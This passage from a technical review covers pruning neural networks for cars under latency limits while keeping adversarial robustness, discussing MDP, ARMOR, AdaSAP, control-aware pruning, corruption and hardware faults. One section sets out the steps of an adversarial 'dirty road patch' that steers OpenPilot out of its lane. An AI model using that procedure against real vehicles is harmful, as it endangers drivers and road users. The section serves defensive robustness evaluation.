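Later evidence is mixed. In 2021, Vemparala and colleagues found that an unpruned ResNet20 resisted PGD better than a ResNet56 pruned to require similar computation, although the ResNet20's clean accuracy was two points lower. The benchmark's tables include no small dense networks. The closest substitute is RobustBird, which finds a sparse network early and then trains it on its own, whereas HYDRA prunes a fully trained robust network. At 90% sparsity, the two methods had nearly the same accuracy under AutoAttack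 on ResNet-18 (43.35% for RobustBird and 43.34% for HYDRA), but HYDRA was two points better on VGG-16.

A narrow network also has regular layers, which helped the thin HRNets run faster than pruned ones with the same number of operations. Ye and colleagues' pruned networks have this speed advantage too, because every layer is pruned by the same fraction. HARP and TwinRep may lose some of it because their layers are uneven, which accounts for some of their robustness.

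## Pruning to a latency limit while protecting robustness

A robust pruning method that keeps half of a network's operations doesn't guarantee that the network will finish in time. In a car, the limit has to apply to latency itself:

$$\min_{\theta,\, m} \;\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \; L(\theta \odot m,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad t(m) \le T$$

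Here *t*(*m*) is the latency of the network left by mask *m*, measured on one named device with a fixed compiler, number format and power mode. *T* is the time the deadline leaves for this network. If the car has 100 milliseconds from sensor to decision and its other programs need 80, *T* is 20 milliseconds. A dense layer takes practically the same time whatever its weights are, so adversarial fine-tuning after pruning can't push the latency above *T*.

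### Two blocks and one deadline

Suppose a traffic-light network consists of two blocks, A and B, which take 12 milliseconds each, and the latency limit *T* is 20 milliseconds. An engineer can halve the channels in either block, which cuts A's time to 7 milliseconds and B's to 8. The last row of the table assumes that the increases in loss add up.

| Choice | Latency | Rise in clean loss | Rise in loss under attack |
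|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both | 24 ms | 0 | 0 |
| Halve A | 19 ms | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Halve B | 20 ms | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Halve both | 15 ms | 0.05 | 0.13 |

A method that minimises the clean loss removes half of A's channels, while one that minimises the loss under attack removes half of B's. Both networks meet the deadline, but a test on clean images would favour the first, which is easier to fool. Adversarial fine-tuning would probably narrow the gap, but it can't restore the channels removed from A.

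The choice also depends on an accurate latency estimate. If the limit were 19.5 milliseconds, halving B alone would not meet it, and halving A would be the best remaining choice. An error of half a millisecond can therefore raise the loss under attack by 0.07.

### Three ways to state the limit

| Limit on | What the engineer needs first | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | The size of each layer | Memory traffic, start-up times, awkward channel counts |
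| Measured layer times | A few hours of timing on the device | Effects between layers, other programs |
| Times from a model of the accelerator | Equations and constants for one chip design | Whatever the equations leave out |

An operation count, such as the one in BMW's hardware loss, is the easiest latency estimate to include in training but the least reliable. In the Stellantis tests, the pruned HRNet-48 took 55% longer to run than HRNet-32 with the same number of operations.

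*On Hardware-Aware Design and Optimization of Edge Intelligence* (2026) notes that pruning methods have difficulty hitting a target latency, so engineers repeat the cycle of training, pruning and fine-tuning. It describes ZeroBN, a method that avoids this repetition by using a latency predictor during training. The predictor finds the compression ratio that meets the latency limit, and ZeroBN temporarily excludes that share of the channels, choosing them by their scaling factors.

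### NVIDIA's tables of measured times

In *MDP* (2025), Sun, Lakshmanan and colleagues at NVIDIA present a pruning method of the same name. It starts from a trained network and takes the latency limit into account when deciding both how many channels each layer keeps and which blocks to remove entirely.

It first assigns a value to each possible layer size. For a convolutional network, it scores every channel by the estimated change in loss, sorts the scores from highest to lowest, and computes running totals. Channel scores of 0.9, 1.3, 0.2 and 0.5 give totals of 1.3, 2.2, 2.7 and 2.9, so keeping two channels has a value of 2.2.

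The next step is to time each layer on the target device with different numbers of input and output channels. The results form a table *C<sub>i</sub>* for layer *i*. To look up a time, MDP represents the chosen channel count as a list ω<sub>i</sub> of zeros with a single one. If the layer keeps three channels, the one is in third place. The latency of the whole network is then

$$t(\omega) = \sum_i \omega_{i-1}^{\top}\, C_i\, \omega_i$$

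which takes one cell from each table and adds them up. Each block *b* also has a switch κ<sub>b</sub>. Setting it to zero removes the block's importance and its latency together, and the shortcut around the block keeps the network connected. The complete problem is

$$\max_{\omega,\,\kappa} \; \sum_b \kappa_b\, I_b(\omega) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_b \kappa_b\, t_b(\omega) \le T$$

where *I<sub>b</sub>* is the summed importance of what block *b* keeps. A standard solver finds the layer sizes and switches in one pass. The program then keeps the highest-scoring channels in each layer and fine-tunes the network.

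HALP, an earlier latency-aware method, estimates latency from each layer's output channels alone. If pruning also removes input channels, the estimate doesn't include the time saved, so HALP may overestimate the latency and remove more channels than needed to meet the limit.

For a ResNet-50, the timing took 152 minutes, about 23% as long as training, and the solver took about five seconds. A carmaker that changes the latency limit can reuse the tables and repeat only the solving and fine-tuning.

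The results below cover ResNet-50 on ImageNet and the 3D object detector StreamPETR on the nuScenes driving dataset. Accuracy means the share of correct answers for ResNet-50 and mean average precision for StreamPETR. Before pruning, ResNet-50 scored 76.2% and StreamPETR scored 44.9%.

| Network and pruning ratio | HALP, accuracy | HALP, speedup | MDP, accuracy | MDP, speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
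| ResNet-50, 70% | 74.5% | 2.55× | 74.8% | 3.06× |
| ResNet-50, 85% | 68.1% | 3.90× | 70.0% | 5.21× |
| StreamPETR, 45% | 44.6% | 1.16× | 45.1% | 1.18× |
| StreamPETR, 60% | 42.7% | 1.25× | 42.7% | 1.28× |
| StreamPETR, 70% | 37.3% | 1.34× | 39.4% | 1.36× |

MDP clearly improves on HALP for ResNet-50 but only slightly for the driving model StreamPETR. The StreamPETR result is more relevant to a car because Sun and colleagues timed that model on one input at a time, using a desktop RTX 3090. They timed ResNet-50 on batches of 256 images, which use a graphics card more fully than a car's camera does. Pruning made StreamPETR 18% faster with no loss of accuracy, but the most heavily pruned version was only 36% faster and lost more than five points.

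A pruned network can also exceed its latency limit. The supplement to *MDP* describes the 85% ResNet-50 as targeting an 85% cut in latency, which would make it 6.7 times as fast. Its measured speedup was 5.21, so 19% of the latency remained instead of 15%, which is more than a quarter over the limit. The latency tables cover only convolutions, and the time for other operations probably explains much of the difference. Pruned image transformers came much closer to their apparent targets. An engineer should therefore time the finished network and, if it is too slow, run the solver again with a lower limit.

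### Adding attacks to the timing tables

None of the experiments in *MDP* includes an adversarial attack, and the method computes its importance scores from clean images. In the two-block example, it would halve block A.

The latency limit may also lead to pruning layers that a robust network needs. In the 85% ResNet-50, MDP removed the most from the early layers because they take the most time, whereas HARP avoided a collapse at extreme sparsity by keeping more of the first layers. The conditions were very different, but the results suggest that the layers where pruning saves the most time are not always safe to prune.

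MDP's solver accepts any importance score, so an engineer could start from an adversarially trained network, score its channels on attacked images and finish with adversarial fine-tuning. The score would have to keep its sign, because a channel that helps the attacker more than the network has negative robust importance. Squaring the estimate, as one common score does, would make that channel look valuable. Adding up channel scores is also a weakness, because Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their score may become less reliable when many channels are removed at once, and under attack each removal also changes which attack works best.

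An engineer could also adapt HARP by replacing its size penalty with max{*t*/*T* − 1, 0}, where *T* is the latency limit and *t* is the network's estimated latency, interpolated from measured layer times so that it can be reduced by gradient descent. This would make the latency limit part of robust training, though the new penalty would probably need as much tuning as the old one.

### ARMOR's model of the accelerator

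In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) combined robustness and latency in one pruning procedure, but for recognising targets in radar images rather than driving. They used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits an engineer can configure. Because they designed the circuits themselves, they could calculate each layer's latency from equations.

The chip computes several output channels in parallel, one on each processing element. With *P* elements, *C*<sub>in</sub> input channels and *C*<sub>out</sub> output channels on a grid of *H* × *W*, the main part of the time, in clock cycles, is

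$$t \approx \left\lceil \frac{C_{\text{out}}}{P} \right\rceil \big[\, H\,W\,(C_{\text{in}} + 14) + (H-1)\, t_{\text{buffer}} \,\big]$$

where the brackets around the fraction mean rounding up, and *t*<sub>buffer</sub> is the time to load new rows of the input. Take the earlier layer with 64 input channels, 128 filters and a 56 × 56 grid. With 64 elements at 300 megahertz, it needs two passes and about 1.65 milliseconds. Halving both channel counts reduces this to one pass and 0.49 milliseconds, 30% of the original time for 25% of the operations.

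Removing one filter from the full layer saves no time in that layer, because the remaining 127 filters still need two passes. It does save time in the next layer, which has one fewer input channel. An operation count would show a saving in the layer for every filter removed. The equations predicted the latency of convolutional layers to within 2.5% of the figures from AMD's design software.

ARMOR uses these predictions in a loop:

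1. It trains the network on pictures altered by ten-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.
2. For every remaining channel, it predicts the gain *g*, which is the latency saved by removing it, and calculates an importance score *S*.
3. It removes the channel with the highest priority *g*/(*S* + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
4. It attacks the smaller network with 20-step PGD on a small set of pictures and stops if robust accuracy has fallen by more than 5% of its starting value.
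5. Along the way, it saves candidates of decreasing latency, then fine-tunes them for ten epochs on attacked pictures and converts them to 8-bit numbers.

The importance score, *S*, is the estimated change in the clean loss. Wickramasinghe and colleagues argue that this is a reasonable proxy because the network has already learned to resist attacks. But in the two-block example, dividing time saved by *S* gives 500 for A and 100 for B, so ARMOR would cut A first. The PGD check might then stop the loop, but the algorithm has no step for undoing the last cut and trying B. If *S* were the rise in loss under attack, the values would be 50 and 133, and ARMOR would cut B first.

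The main tests use MSTAR, a collection of radar images of ground vehicles in ten classes. The table compares unpruned and pruned versions of three networks, all using 8-bit numbers. The FPGA is an Alveo U280, and the GPU is an RTX 6000 Ada.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | FPGA latency | FPGA energy | GPU latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN, full | 97.0% | 75.3% | 1.080 ms | 29 mJ | 0.525 ms |
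| Attn-CNN, pruned | 97.5% | 73.8% | 0.438 ms | 12 mJ | 0.492 ms |
| AlexNet, full | 92.1% | 74.7% | 0.984 ms | 25 mJ | 0.405 ms |
| AlexNet, pruned | 92.4% | 73.1% | 0.219 ms | 6 mJ | 0.395 ms |
| Two-Stream, full | 94.7% | 83.3% | 0.426 ms | 11 mJ | 0.379 ms |
| Two-Stream, pruned | 94.1% | 82.5% | 0.290 ms | 7 mJ | 0.374 ms |

Pruning made AlexNet 4.5 times as fast on the FPGA and lowered its robust accuracy by 1.6 points. The same pruning made it only 2.5% faster on the GPU. Wickramasinghe and colleagues explain that GPU software handles irregular channel counts poorly, whereas their FPGA design adapts the number of processing elements to the pruned network. A carmaker that uses a standard vehicle computer can't adapt the hardware this way, so it should expect a speedup closer to the GPU's.

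The abstract's figure of up to 68 times lower latency comes from comparing the pruned 8-bit network on the FPGA with the unpruned 32-bit network on a server processor. When both devices ran the same pruned 8-bit network, the FPGA was 8.5 times as fast.

In another experiment, networks pruned using the latency model almost always resisted attack better at a given latency than networks pruned by importance alone, especially when the program removed many channels. Fine-tuning might have reduced this gap, but the experiment did not include it.

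### Choosing a candidate under the limit

ARMOR reduces latency as far as it can while limiting the loss of robustness. In a vehicle, the latency limit is fixed and the goal is to maximise robustness, so an engineer still has to choose among ARMOR's candidates. Wickramasinghe and colleagues list four versions of Attn-CNN for the ZCU104, a smaller FPGA.

| What pruning aimed to reduce | Operations | Latency | Accuracy under PGD |
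|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 585 million | 17.38 ms | 75.7% |
| Operations | 123 million | 5.00 ms | 73.8% |
| On-chip memory | 99 million | 3.97 ms | 72.9% |
| Latency | 80 million | 3.33 ms | 70.8% |

With a limit of 4 milliseconds, the best choice is the network pruned to save memory. The one pruned to reduce latency is faster than necessary and two points less robust. With a limit of 5 milliseconds, the best choice is the network pruned to reduce operations.

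The fastest version also lost 6.5% of its original robust accuracy, more than the permitted 5%. ARMOR checks this limit on a small set of images before fine-tuning and quantisation, so the finished network can exceed it. The true robust accuracies are probably lower than reported, because Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested with PGD but not AutoAttack.

### What 8-bit numbers add

Wickramasinghe and colleagues also measured pruning and quantisation separately and together. These are the accuracies under PGD on MSTAR.

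| Network | Full, 32-bit | Full, 8-bit | Pruned, 32-bit | Pruned, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 75.71% | 75.33% | 74.06% | 73.77% |
| AlexNet | 75.42% | 74.72% | 73.94% | 73.11% |
| Two-Stream | 83.79% | 83.34% | 83.34% | 82.47% |

Quantisation alone caused a loss of less than a point. For Attn-CNN and AlexNet, the loss from pruning and quantisation together is close to the sum of the separate losses. For Two-Stream, the combined loss is 1.3 points and the sum is 0.9, a difference of about ten of the 2,425 test images. The results give little evidence that pruning makes a robust network much more fragile to quantisation.

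Attack results for an 8-bit network are harder to trust, however, because PGD needs an approximate gradient to get past the rounding, and the paper doesn't describe the one it used. On FUSAR-Ship, a collection of radar images of ships, quantising the pruned Attn-CNN lowered clean accuracy from 54.2% to 52.8% but raised accuracy under PGD from 39.8% to 40.7%. Chance or a weaker attack could explain so small a rise. Testing the 8-bit network on attacks prepared with the 32-bit version, and on a black-box attack, would help distinguish between these explanations.

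On the GPU, the unpruned Attn-CNN took 2.822 milliseconds in 32-bit numbers and 0.525 in 8-bit numbers. Pruning the 32-bit version only reduced its latency to 2.454 milliseconds. The larger gain came partly from running the 8-bit network in TensorRT, which optimises networks for speed, whereas the 32-bit network ran in PyTorch, a general research framework. The engineer in the two-block example should try both quantisation and TensorRT before removing any channels. If they bring the full network below 20 milliseconds, neither A nor B needs pruning.

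Hardware faults can also change stored weights. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) reports that adversarially trained networks are more sensitive to these faults than normally trained ones. Protecting the memory that holds the weights may therefore matter more for a robust network.

### How the vehicle sets the limit

A single value of *T* is a simplification, because a car that moves quickly or steers sharply needs faster updates. In *Controller-aware Perception Neural Network Pruning for CPS Safety Optimization* (2026), Chen, Song and colleagues therefore prune for the safety of the whole control system instead of for a fixed latency. They use YOLOv8 to detect objects in KITTI traffic scenes, and a simple formula that uses each object's bounding box to estimate its distance.

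They treat the network's latency *h* as the time between one control command and the next. The perception error *e* is the average relative error in distance, with every missed object counted as an error of 100%. From these two numbers they calculate all the states that the vehicle could reach over a set period. The safety measure *D*(*e*, *h*) is the largest distance between two states that it could reach at the same moment. If *D* grows with latency, a safety threshold leads directly to a latency limit:

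$$T(e) = \max\{\,h : D(e, h) \le D_{\text{safe}}\,\}$$

A less accurate network has less time to respond. Likewise, a network that keeps its distance error low under attack can respond more slowly than one that doesn't.

One of their two systems is an F1/10 car, a racing car at a tenth of full size. Their equations for its sideways position *y* and heading φ are

$$\dot{y} = 6.5\,\varphi, \qquad \dot{\varphi} = 19.685\,u$$

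where *u* is the steering angle. The numbers match a speed of 6.5 metres per second and a distance of 33 centimetres between the axles. If the steering is wrong by *u* for a time *h*, the car drifts sideways by about 64*uh*² metres. An error of 0.05 radians, or about three degrees, moves it 0.8 centimetres in 50 milliseconds but 12.8 centimetres in 200. At half the speed it would drift only a quarter as far, so the controller could wait twice as long for the same drift.

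The other system is a cruise control, which is far less affected by bad perception. With almost nothing pruned, the best reported values of *D* were 3.2 for the F1/10 car and 8.8 for the cruise control. With the worst pruning methods compared, *D* rose about 81,000-fold to 258,083 for the car and about 26-fold to 229 for the cruise control, although the cruise control's network had lost more parameters. A latency limit or accuracy target that suits one vehicle function may therefore be wrong for another.

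In these tests, pruning made the network faster but generally made the system less safe. Chen and colleagues measured latency on an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop card. The full network was probably already fast on that card, so the lost accuracy outweighed the time saved. On a slow vehicle computer, moderate pruning might improve safety.

Readers can learn little about real roads from the thresholds themselves. Chen and colleagues explain that no controller can guarantee to keep the car in its lane if *D* exceeds the lane's width. But apart from a threshold of 1, which no network could meet, their thresholds for the F1/10 car run from 8 to 60. If the unit is metres, even 8 is wider than two ordinary lanes. They also used an average distance error in a worst-case calculation, so the result does not cover a single attacked frame with a much larger error. Their vehicle models were linear, and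 they tested no adversarial attacks.

### The slowest frames

The control analysis assumes that every frame takes the same time, and the experiments with MDP and ARMOR report one speed or latency for each network. For a car, Lin and colleagues' emphasis on the slowest responses suggests a different condition:

$$\Pr\big[\,t(m) \le T\,\big] \ge 0.9999$$

At 30 frames per second, a network that misses its deadline once in 100 frames is late every 3.3 seconds, while one that misses it once in 10,000 frames is late about every five and a half minutes.

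An engineer can't easily get this probability from a table of layer times. The layers' average times add up to the network's average, but their 99th percentiles don't add up to the network's 99th percentile. Adding the layers' longest times gives a safer estimate, which is too pessimistic if the delays are independent. But they may not be independent, because another program that takes over the memory can slow every layer in the same frame. The engineer therefore has to time the complete network while the car's other programs are running.

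ARMOR's design for the larger FPGA should have more predictable latency because data flow from layer to layer through dedicated circuits. The design for the smaller FPGA sends intermediate results to external memory, where waiting times can vary.

Unpredictable timing can also reduce robustness by forcing the engineer to prune more. Suppose the slowest frames in the two-block example take 3 milliseconds longer than the average. Halving B then gives a worst-case latency of 23 milliseconds and halving A gives 22, so the engineer has to halve both blocks to meet the 20-millisecond limit. This raises the loss under attack by 0.13 instead of 0.03. The engineer could keep block A intact only by eliminating the extra delay completely, because halving B alone brings the average latency to exactly 20 milliseconds.

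## Whether results on small images hold for driving

On CIFAR-10, every wrong answer counts the same. In a car, some errors have no effect and others cause a crash.

### From a label to a steering command

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. A detector that works on 640 × 640 pixels receives about 1.2 million, 400 times as many. If an attacker changes every value by 8/255, the change to the larger image is 20 times as large in the ‖·‖₂ norm. The image's own signal also grows, so a larger image is not necessarily easier to attack. But each PGD step takes far more computation, which makes adversarial training computationally demanding and thorough testing less likely.

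Detectors can also fail in more ways than classifiers. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a defence for detectors in cars, counts an attack as successful if the detector misses an object, misclassifies it or places its box badly. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 measures only misclassification. In segmentation, an attack could erase a distant pedestrian and barely change the average score.

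A compressed network may place its bounding boxes less steadily from frame to frame, even when it is not under attack. *Recti-Q* (2026), a study of quantised networks for robots, warns that unstable boxes can disturb the programs that predict movements and plan a path. Pruning might also make boxes less stable.

Many cars combine cameras with other sensors, such as lidar, which measures distances with laser light. An altered picture doesn't change the lidar's readings, but an altered object can cause errors in both. *SecureNN* (Lin and Chen, 2021), a research project summary, describes a 3D-printed object that both camera and lidar fail to detect, with a success rate above 91% on industry-grade systems. A camera network that resists attack therefore protects only part of the system.

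Whether an error matters depends on how the car responds. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (2019) notes that most earlier attacks had no demonstrated physical effect, and it measures its own attacks by the lane violations and crashes they cause in the CARLA simulator. A pruned network could lose several points of robust accuracy without leaving its lane more often if the extra errors fell on isolated frames, or keep its robust accuracy and drive worse if the errors came in long runs.

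### A dirty road patch that steers the car

In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), Sato, Shen and colleagues attacked the lane centring of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. OpenPilot's network finds points on the lane lines in the camera picture. Other programs fit curves to these points, plan a path midway between the curves and calculate the steering angle.

On the cars in the study, OpenPilot lets the steering turn at most 0.25 degrees every 10 milliseconds. At 72 km/h, fooling the network completely on a single frame moves the car at most 0.3 millimetres sideways, but the car has to drift 73.5 centimetres to leave its lane on a highway. The attack must therefore work on many frames in a row, while the car's drift changes what the camera sees in each frame.

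The attacker prepares a patch that looks like a dirty road repair:

1. A program takes a recorded drive, converts the frames to a view from above and places the patch on the road.
2. It runs OpenPilot on each frame, predicts where the resulting steering would take the car, and shifts and rotates the next frame to match.
3. It calculates how each part of the patch should change to bend the planned path further, averages this over the frames, and updates the patch.
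4. It restricts the pattern to greys darker than the lane lines, redraws any lane lines that the patch covers, and starts again until the predicted drift is large enough.

Sato and colleagues tested attacks in 80 scenarios from recorded drives, using patches 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long. Between 97.5% and 100% of the attacks succeeded, depending on how inconspicuous the patch had to be. Successful attacks took about 0.9 seconds on average, less than the 2.5 seconds or so a driver needs to react.

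They also compared the patch with two simpler attacks. One optimises the pattern for a single frame seen from different positions and angles. The other paints a false lane line.

| Length of patch | Optimised over the drive | Optimised for one frame | Painted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66.3% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| 18 m | 82.5% | 8.8% | 13.8% |
| 24 m | 90.8% | 21.3% | 31.3% |
| 36 m | 100.0% | 50.0% | 53.8% |

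Testing a pruned lane network only with the single-frame attack could make a 12-metre patch seem harmless. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2021) also found painted lines less effective than the dirty patch, but considered them a more serious weakness because they are easy for anyone to apply.

The attack also worked with a printed patch, which made OpenPilot steer 24.5 degrees to the left on a 1:12 scale model road, close to the planned 23.4. Without the patch, OpenPilot steered 0.9 degrees to the right. Sato and colleagues then tested a real Toyota Camry by feeding false lane readings into the system after the network. The car hit cardboard boxes in all ten trials, and automatic emergency braking never intervened. This test measured the consequences of a successful attack, and a more resistant network would not have changed the result.

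### What resistance to small changes implies for patches

Wu and colleagues write a picture *X* with a patch *P* in it as

$$X_{\text{adv}} = M \odot A(P) + (1 - M) \odot X$$

where *A* places the patch in the scene with the right size and angle, and *M* contains ones where the patch is and zeros elsewhere. (This *M* marks pixels and has nothing to do with pruning.) They assume that an attacker can place patterns on or near objects, or project them, but can't alter the camera's digital output or every pixel. For most attackers outside the car, that is more realistic than a change of up to 8/255 to every pixel value.

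A guarantee against small pixel changes does not necessarily cover patch attacks. At the middle of its three visibility settings, the dirty road patch changed pixel values by 0.033 on average, or about 8/255, but its largest change was 0.2, or 51/255. A network that provably resists every change up to 8/255 therefore has no guarantee against this patch. With the Lipschitz certificate, a guarantee up to 51/255 would need a margin more than six times as large as one up to 8/255. A guarantee against every pattern inside a patch also does not cover small changes outside it.

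In a simple model, the error in the planned path is a weighted sum of the changes to all pixel values, with weights of equal size. Changing every value by 8/255 in the worst direction then has about the same effect as a patch that changes 16% of the values by 0.2, or 6% of them by 0.5. A larger patch does more damage than the small changes. Real networks react more strongly to some parts of a picture, so a well-placed patch can do the same damage with less area.

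A physical attack is also restricted in ways that PGD isn't, because one printed pattern has to work from many distances and in changing light. Lin and Chen report that a T-shirt designed to hide its wearer from the detector YOLOv2 succeeded 74% of the time in digital pictures and 57% in the physical world.

Some resistance probably carries over, because both attacks exploit directions in which the network amplifies changes, but the amount is uncertain. Sato and colleagues tested five defences that only transform the input, such as blurring it or adding noise. None of them reduced the attack's success below 99% without harming normal driving. These defences don't retrain the network, so the results can't show whether adversarial training would work. Wu and colleagues argue that adversarial training often overfits to the attacks used in training. They report that their own defence, trained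 only on clean pictures, generalised better than the adversarially trained detectors they compared it with. Robust accuracy at 8/255 is therefore weak evidence of resistance to patches, and a carmaker would need to test that separately.

Pruning alone is unlikely to stop an adversarial patch designed for the unpruned network from working. Patches transferred between three OpenPilot lane networks 63% of the time on average, although the networks' designs differed considerably. A pruned network is usually much more similar to its original than those networks were to each other.

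### Pruned driving networks under attack

No one appears to have published a test of a robustly pruned detector, segmentation network or driving policy under a strong adaptive attack, meaning one designed against the finished pruned network by someone who knows how it works. In 2021, Houben and colleagues called robust pruning for detection and segmentation an open research challenge. Testing the lane network this way would require using the pruned network's own gradients to make a new dirty road patch, then tracking the car's predicted drift over the whole drive.

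Two studies of new attacks come closest, but both test ordinary pruning as a defence. *NumbOD* (2024) attacks object detectors pruned at rates from 0 to 0.8, and reports that the attack stayed strong even as the detectors came close to failing. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) prunes two versions of SAM3, a large model that outlines whatever object a user asks for. As the pruning rate rose from 0 to 0.6, overlap with the correct outlines fell from about 70% to below 5% on clean images. Under attack, it stayed close to zero at every pruning rate.

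SAM3, like Wang and colleagues' normally trained CIFAR-10 network, had almost no resistance to adversarial attacks before pruning, so there was little for pruning to remove. The results are good evidence against using pruning as a defence, but they can't show how much resistance an adversarially trained detector would keep after pruning.

Adversarial training works for full-size driving networks. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022), Choi and Tian attacked a YOLO detector's score for whether a box contains any object. Training on such attacks raised mean average precision under attack by up to 21% on KITTI traffic scenes and 12% on a second traffic dataset. *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) trained segmentation networks on attacked Cityscapes street scenes with a budget of 0.03, close to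 the usual 8/255. An engineer could start HARP or TwinRep from either kind of network, though nobody seems to have reported doing so.

The poster for the SecureNN project presents pruned detectors, including one for lidar that takes 97 milliseconds, alongside attacks such as the dirty road patch and the object that evades camera and lidar detection. It shows no results for the pruned detectors under any of these attacks.

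The most relevant pruning test for driving policies does not include adversarial attacks. *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026) trains a policy by reinforcement learning in Gym-Duckietown, a simulator of small robot cars, then compresses it in stages and tests it on five sets of driving tasks after each stage. The policy first lost driving ability at the structured pruning stage. According to the paper, a single score is not enough because average scores may not reflect whether a policy can drive safely around other road users. Pedley and colleagues attacked pruned policies, but those policies controlled simulated robots and did not use a camera.

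### Fog, noise and dirt

Corruption robustness is separate from adversarial robustness because weather isn't chosen to exploit the network's weak points. Suppose an output is the sum of 10,000 equally weighted inputs. An attacker who raises every input by ε raises the output by 10,000ε times the weight. Random noise that raises or lowers each input by ε mostly cancels out, and typically changes the output by only 100ε times the weight. A network can therefore handle noise well and still fail under an attack of the same size. Adversarial training at 8/255 also doesn't prepare a network for thick fog, which changes many pixels by far more.

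Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein pruned normally trained networks and fine-tuned them for 40 epochs in *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*, a 2024 study led from the car supplier Continental. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, which adds 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to the CIFAR-10 test images at five strengths. Accuracy fell from above 90% on clean images to below 55% at the highest strength, with or without pruning.

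Mitra and colleagues conclude that pruning does not harm corruption robustness. Their results support this for pruning single weights and, up to a point, filters. However, pruning channels made a ResNet-164 less robust at every strength of corruption once the pruning rate reached about 60%. They suggest that the information needed to cope with corruption is spread over many channels, which would favour wide networks.

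The filter results also involve less pruning than the rates suggest. In ResNet-110, the program removed filters only from the first layer of each block in the first of three stages, so a rate of 70% left most of the network unpruned. In VGG-16, it pruned only seven of the 13 convolutional layers.

The study also measured calibration, which compares a network's confidence with how often it is right. If a network is 90% confident about each of 100 pictures and gets 80 right, the gap is ten points. Unstructured pruning reduced the average gap at every rate, and structured pruning kept it at or below its original level up to rates of 40 to 50%. Calibration matters in a car because other programs may use the confidence to decide whether to brake or wait for another frame. But strong corruption raised the calibration error by more than 400%, so the confidence is least reliable in the conditions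 where it is most needed.

Larger pictures give a less favourable result. Bair, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Pruning for Robust Sparse Networks*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University and NVIDIA, tested pruned networks on ImageNet-C, a corrupted version of ImageNet. Their method, AdaSAP, looks for weights that still give a low loss after small harmful changes. For the weights *w*, with the channels numbered by *i*, it solves

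$$\min_w \; \max_{\|\epsilon_i\| \le \rho_i} \; L(w + \epsilon), \qquad \rho_i = \rho_{\max} - \frac{s_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}\,(\rho_{\max} - \rho_{\min})$$

where *s<sub>i</sub>* is the channel's importance score. (The full method also rescales the change to suit the size of the weights.) If ρ may range from 0.1 to 1, channels with scores of 1, 2 and 5 get limits of 1, 0.78 and 0.1. The least important channel has to tolerate the largest changes, so removing it later does less harm. After pruning, AdaSAP treats all remaining channels alike and continues to train them against harmful changes in their weights.

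The table shows results for ResNet-50. The comparison method in the upper half scores channels by the estimated change in loss. HALP and the last version of AdaSAP choose channels by their effect on latency, and both made the network 2.6 times as fast.

| Method | Parameters kept | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 100% | 77.3% | 42.5% |
| Estimated change in loss | 42% | 75.9% | 37.8% |
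| AdaSAP | 40% | 77.3% | 41.2% |
| Estimated change in loss | 20% | 73.6% | 33.9% |
| AdaSAP | 20% | 74.6% | 37.3% |
| HALP | 43% | 74.5% | 35.0% |
| AdaSAP, for latency | 41% | 75.4% | 37.9% |

With ordinary pruning to 20% of the parameters, the network lost 3.8 points on clean pictures and 8.5 on corrupted ones. The Continental study may not have found such a loss because CIFAR-10 is easy and its networks had more capacity than they needed. AdaSAP reduced the loss on corrupted pictures to 5.2 points. Most of this gain doesn't require different limits for different channels, since using the same limit for all of them reached 36.7% at almost the same size.

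Bair and colleagues also pruned a detector for everyday photographs. With 40% of its parameters left, the detector had a mean average precision of 62.0 on corrupted pictures when pruned with AdaSAP and 58.3 when pruned with HALP. They list no unpruned detector for comparison, so it is unclear how much precision pruning loses. AdaSAP roughly doubles training time, from about 17 hours to 32 in one example. Bair and colleagues acknowledge that their test pictures don't fully represent the corruptions that a car encounters, and their main experiments include no adversarial attacks.

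In 2026, *Recti-Q* found that quantisation, another form of compression, could make networks less robust to corruption while preserving their clean accuracy. Its method repairs the loss without retraining the quantised network, which would be useful to a carmaker that can't repeat the whole training. Whether a similar repair would work after channel pruning is an open question.

### Faults in stored weights

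Unlike attacks and fog, which change the image, hardware faults change the network itself. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, from August 2026, simulates faults that fix weights at zero, as a defective memory cell might. This has the same effect as pruning random weights without fine-tuning.

The study uses a network with three convolutional layers that classifies handwritten digits. It removes the smallest individual weights, retrains the network, and then disables growing shares of the remaining weights. The table shows the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under PGD with a budget of 0.3, ± one standard deviation over five runs.

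| Weights pruned | No faults | 40% of remaining weights faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.2% ± 0.9 | 60.5% ± 29.5 |
| 20% | 92.3% ± 1.5 | 71.1% ± 10.6 |
| 40% | 91.3% ± 1.3 | 81.1% ± 4.7 |
| 60% | 92.3% ± 1.3 | 79.0% ± 7.4 |
| 80% | 89.6% ± 1.3 | 54.8% ± 17.8 |

Moderately pruned networks seem to tolerate faults best, but the runs vary so much that this could be chance. Adversarial training had a clearer effect. Once more than about 20% of the weights were faulty, adversarially trained networks lost clean accuracy noticeably faster than normally trained ones. The proposed explanation, which the experiment doesn't test directly, is that adversarial training moves the network's decision boundary away from the training images and faults push it back.

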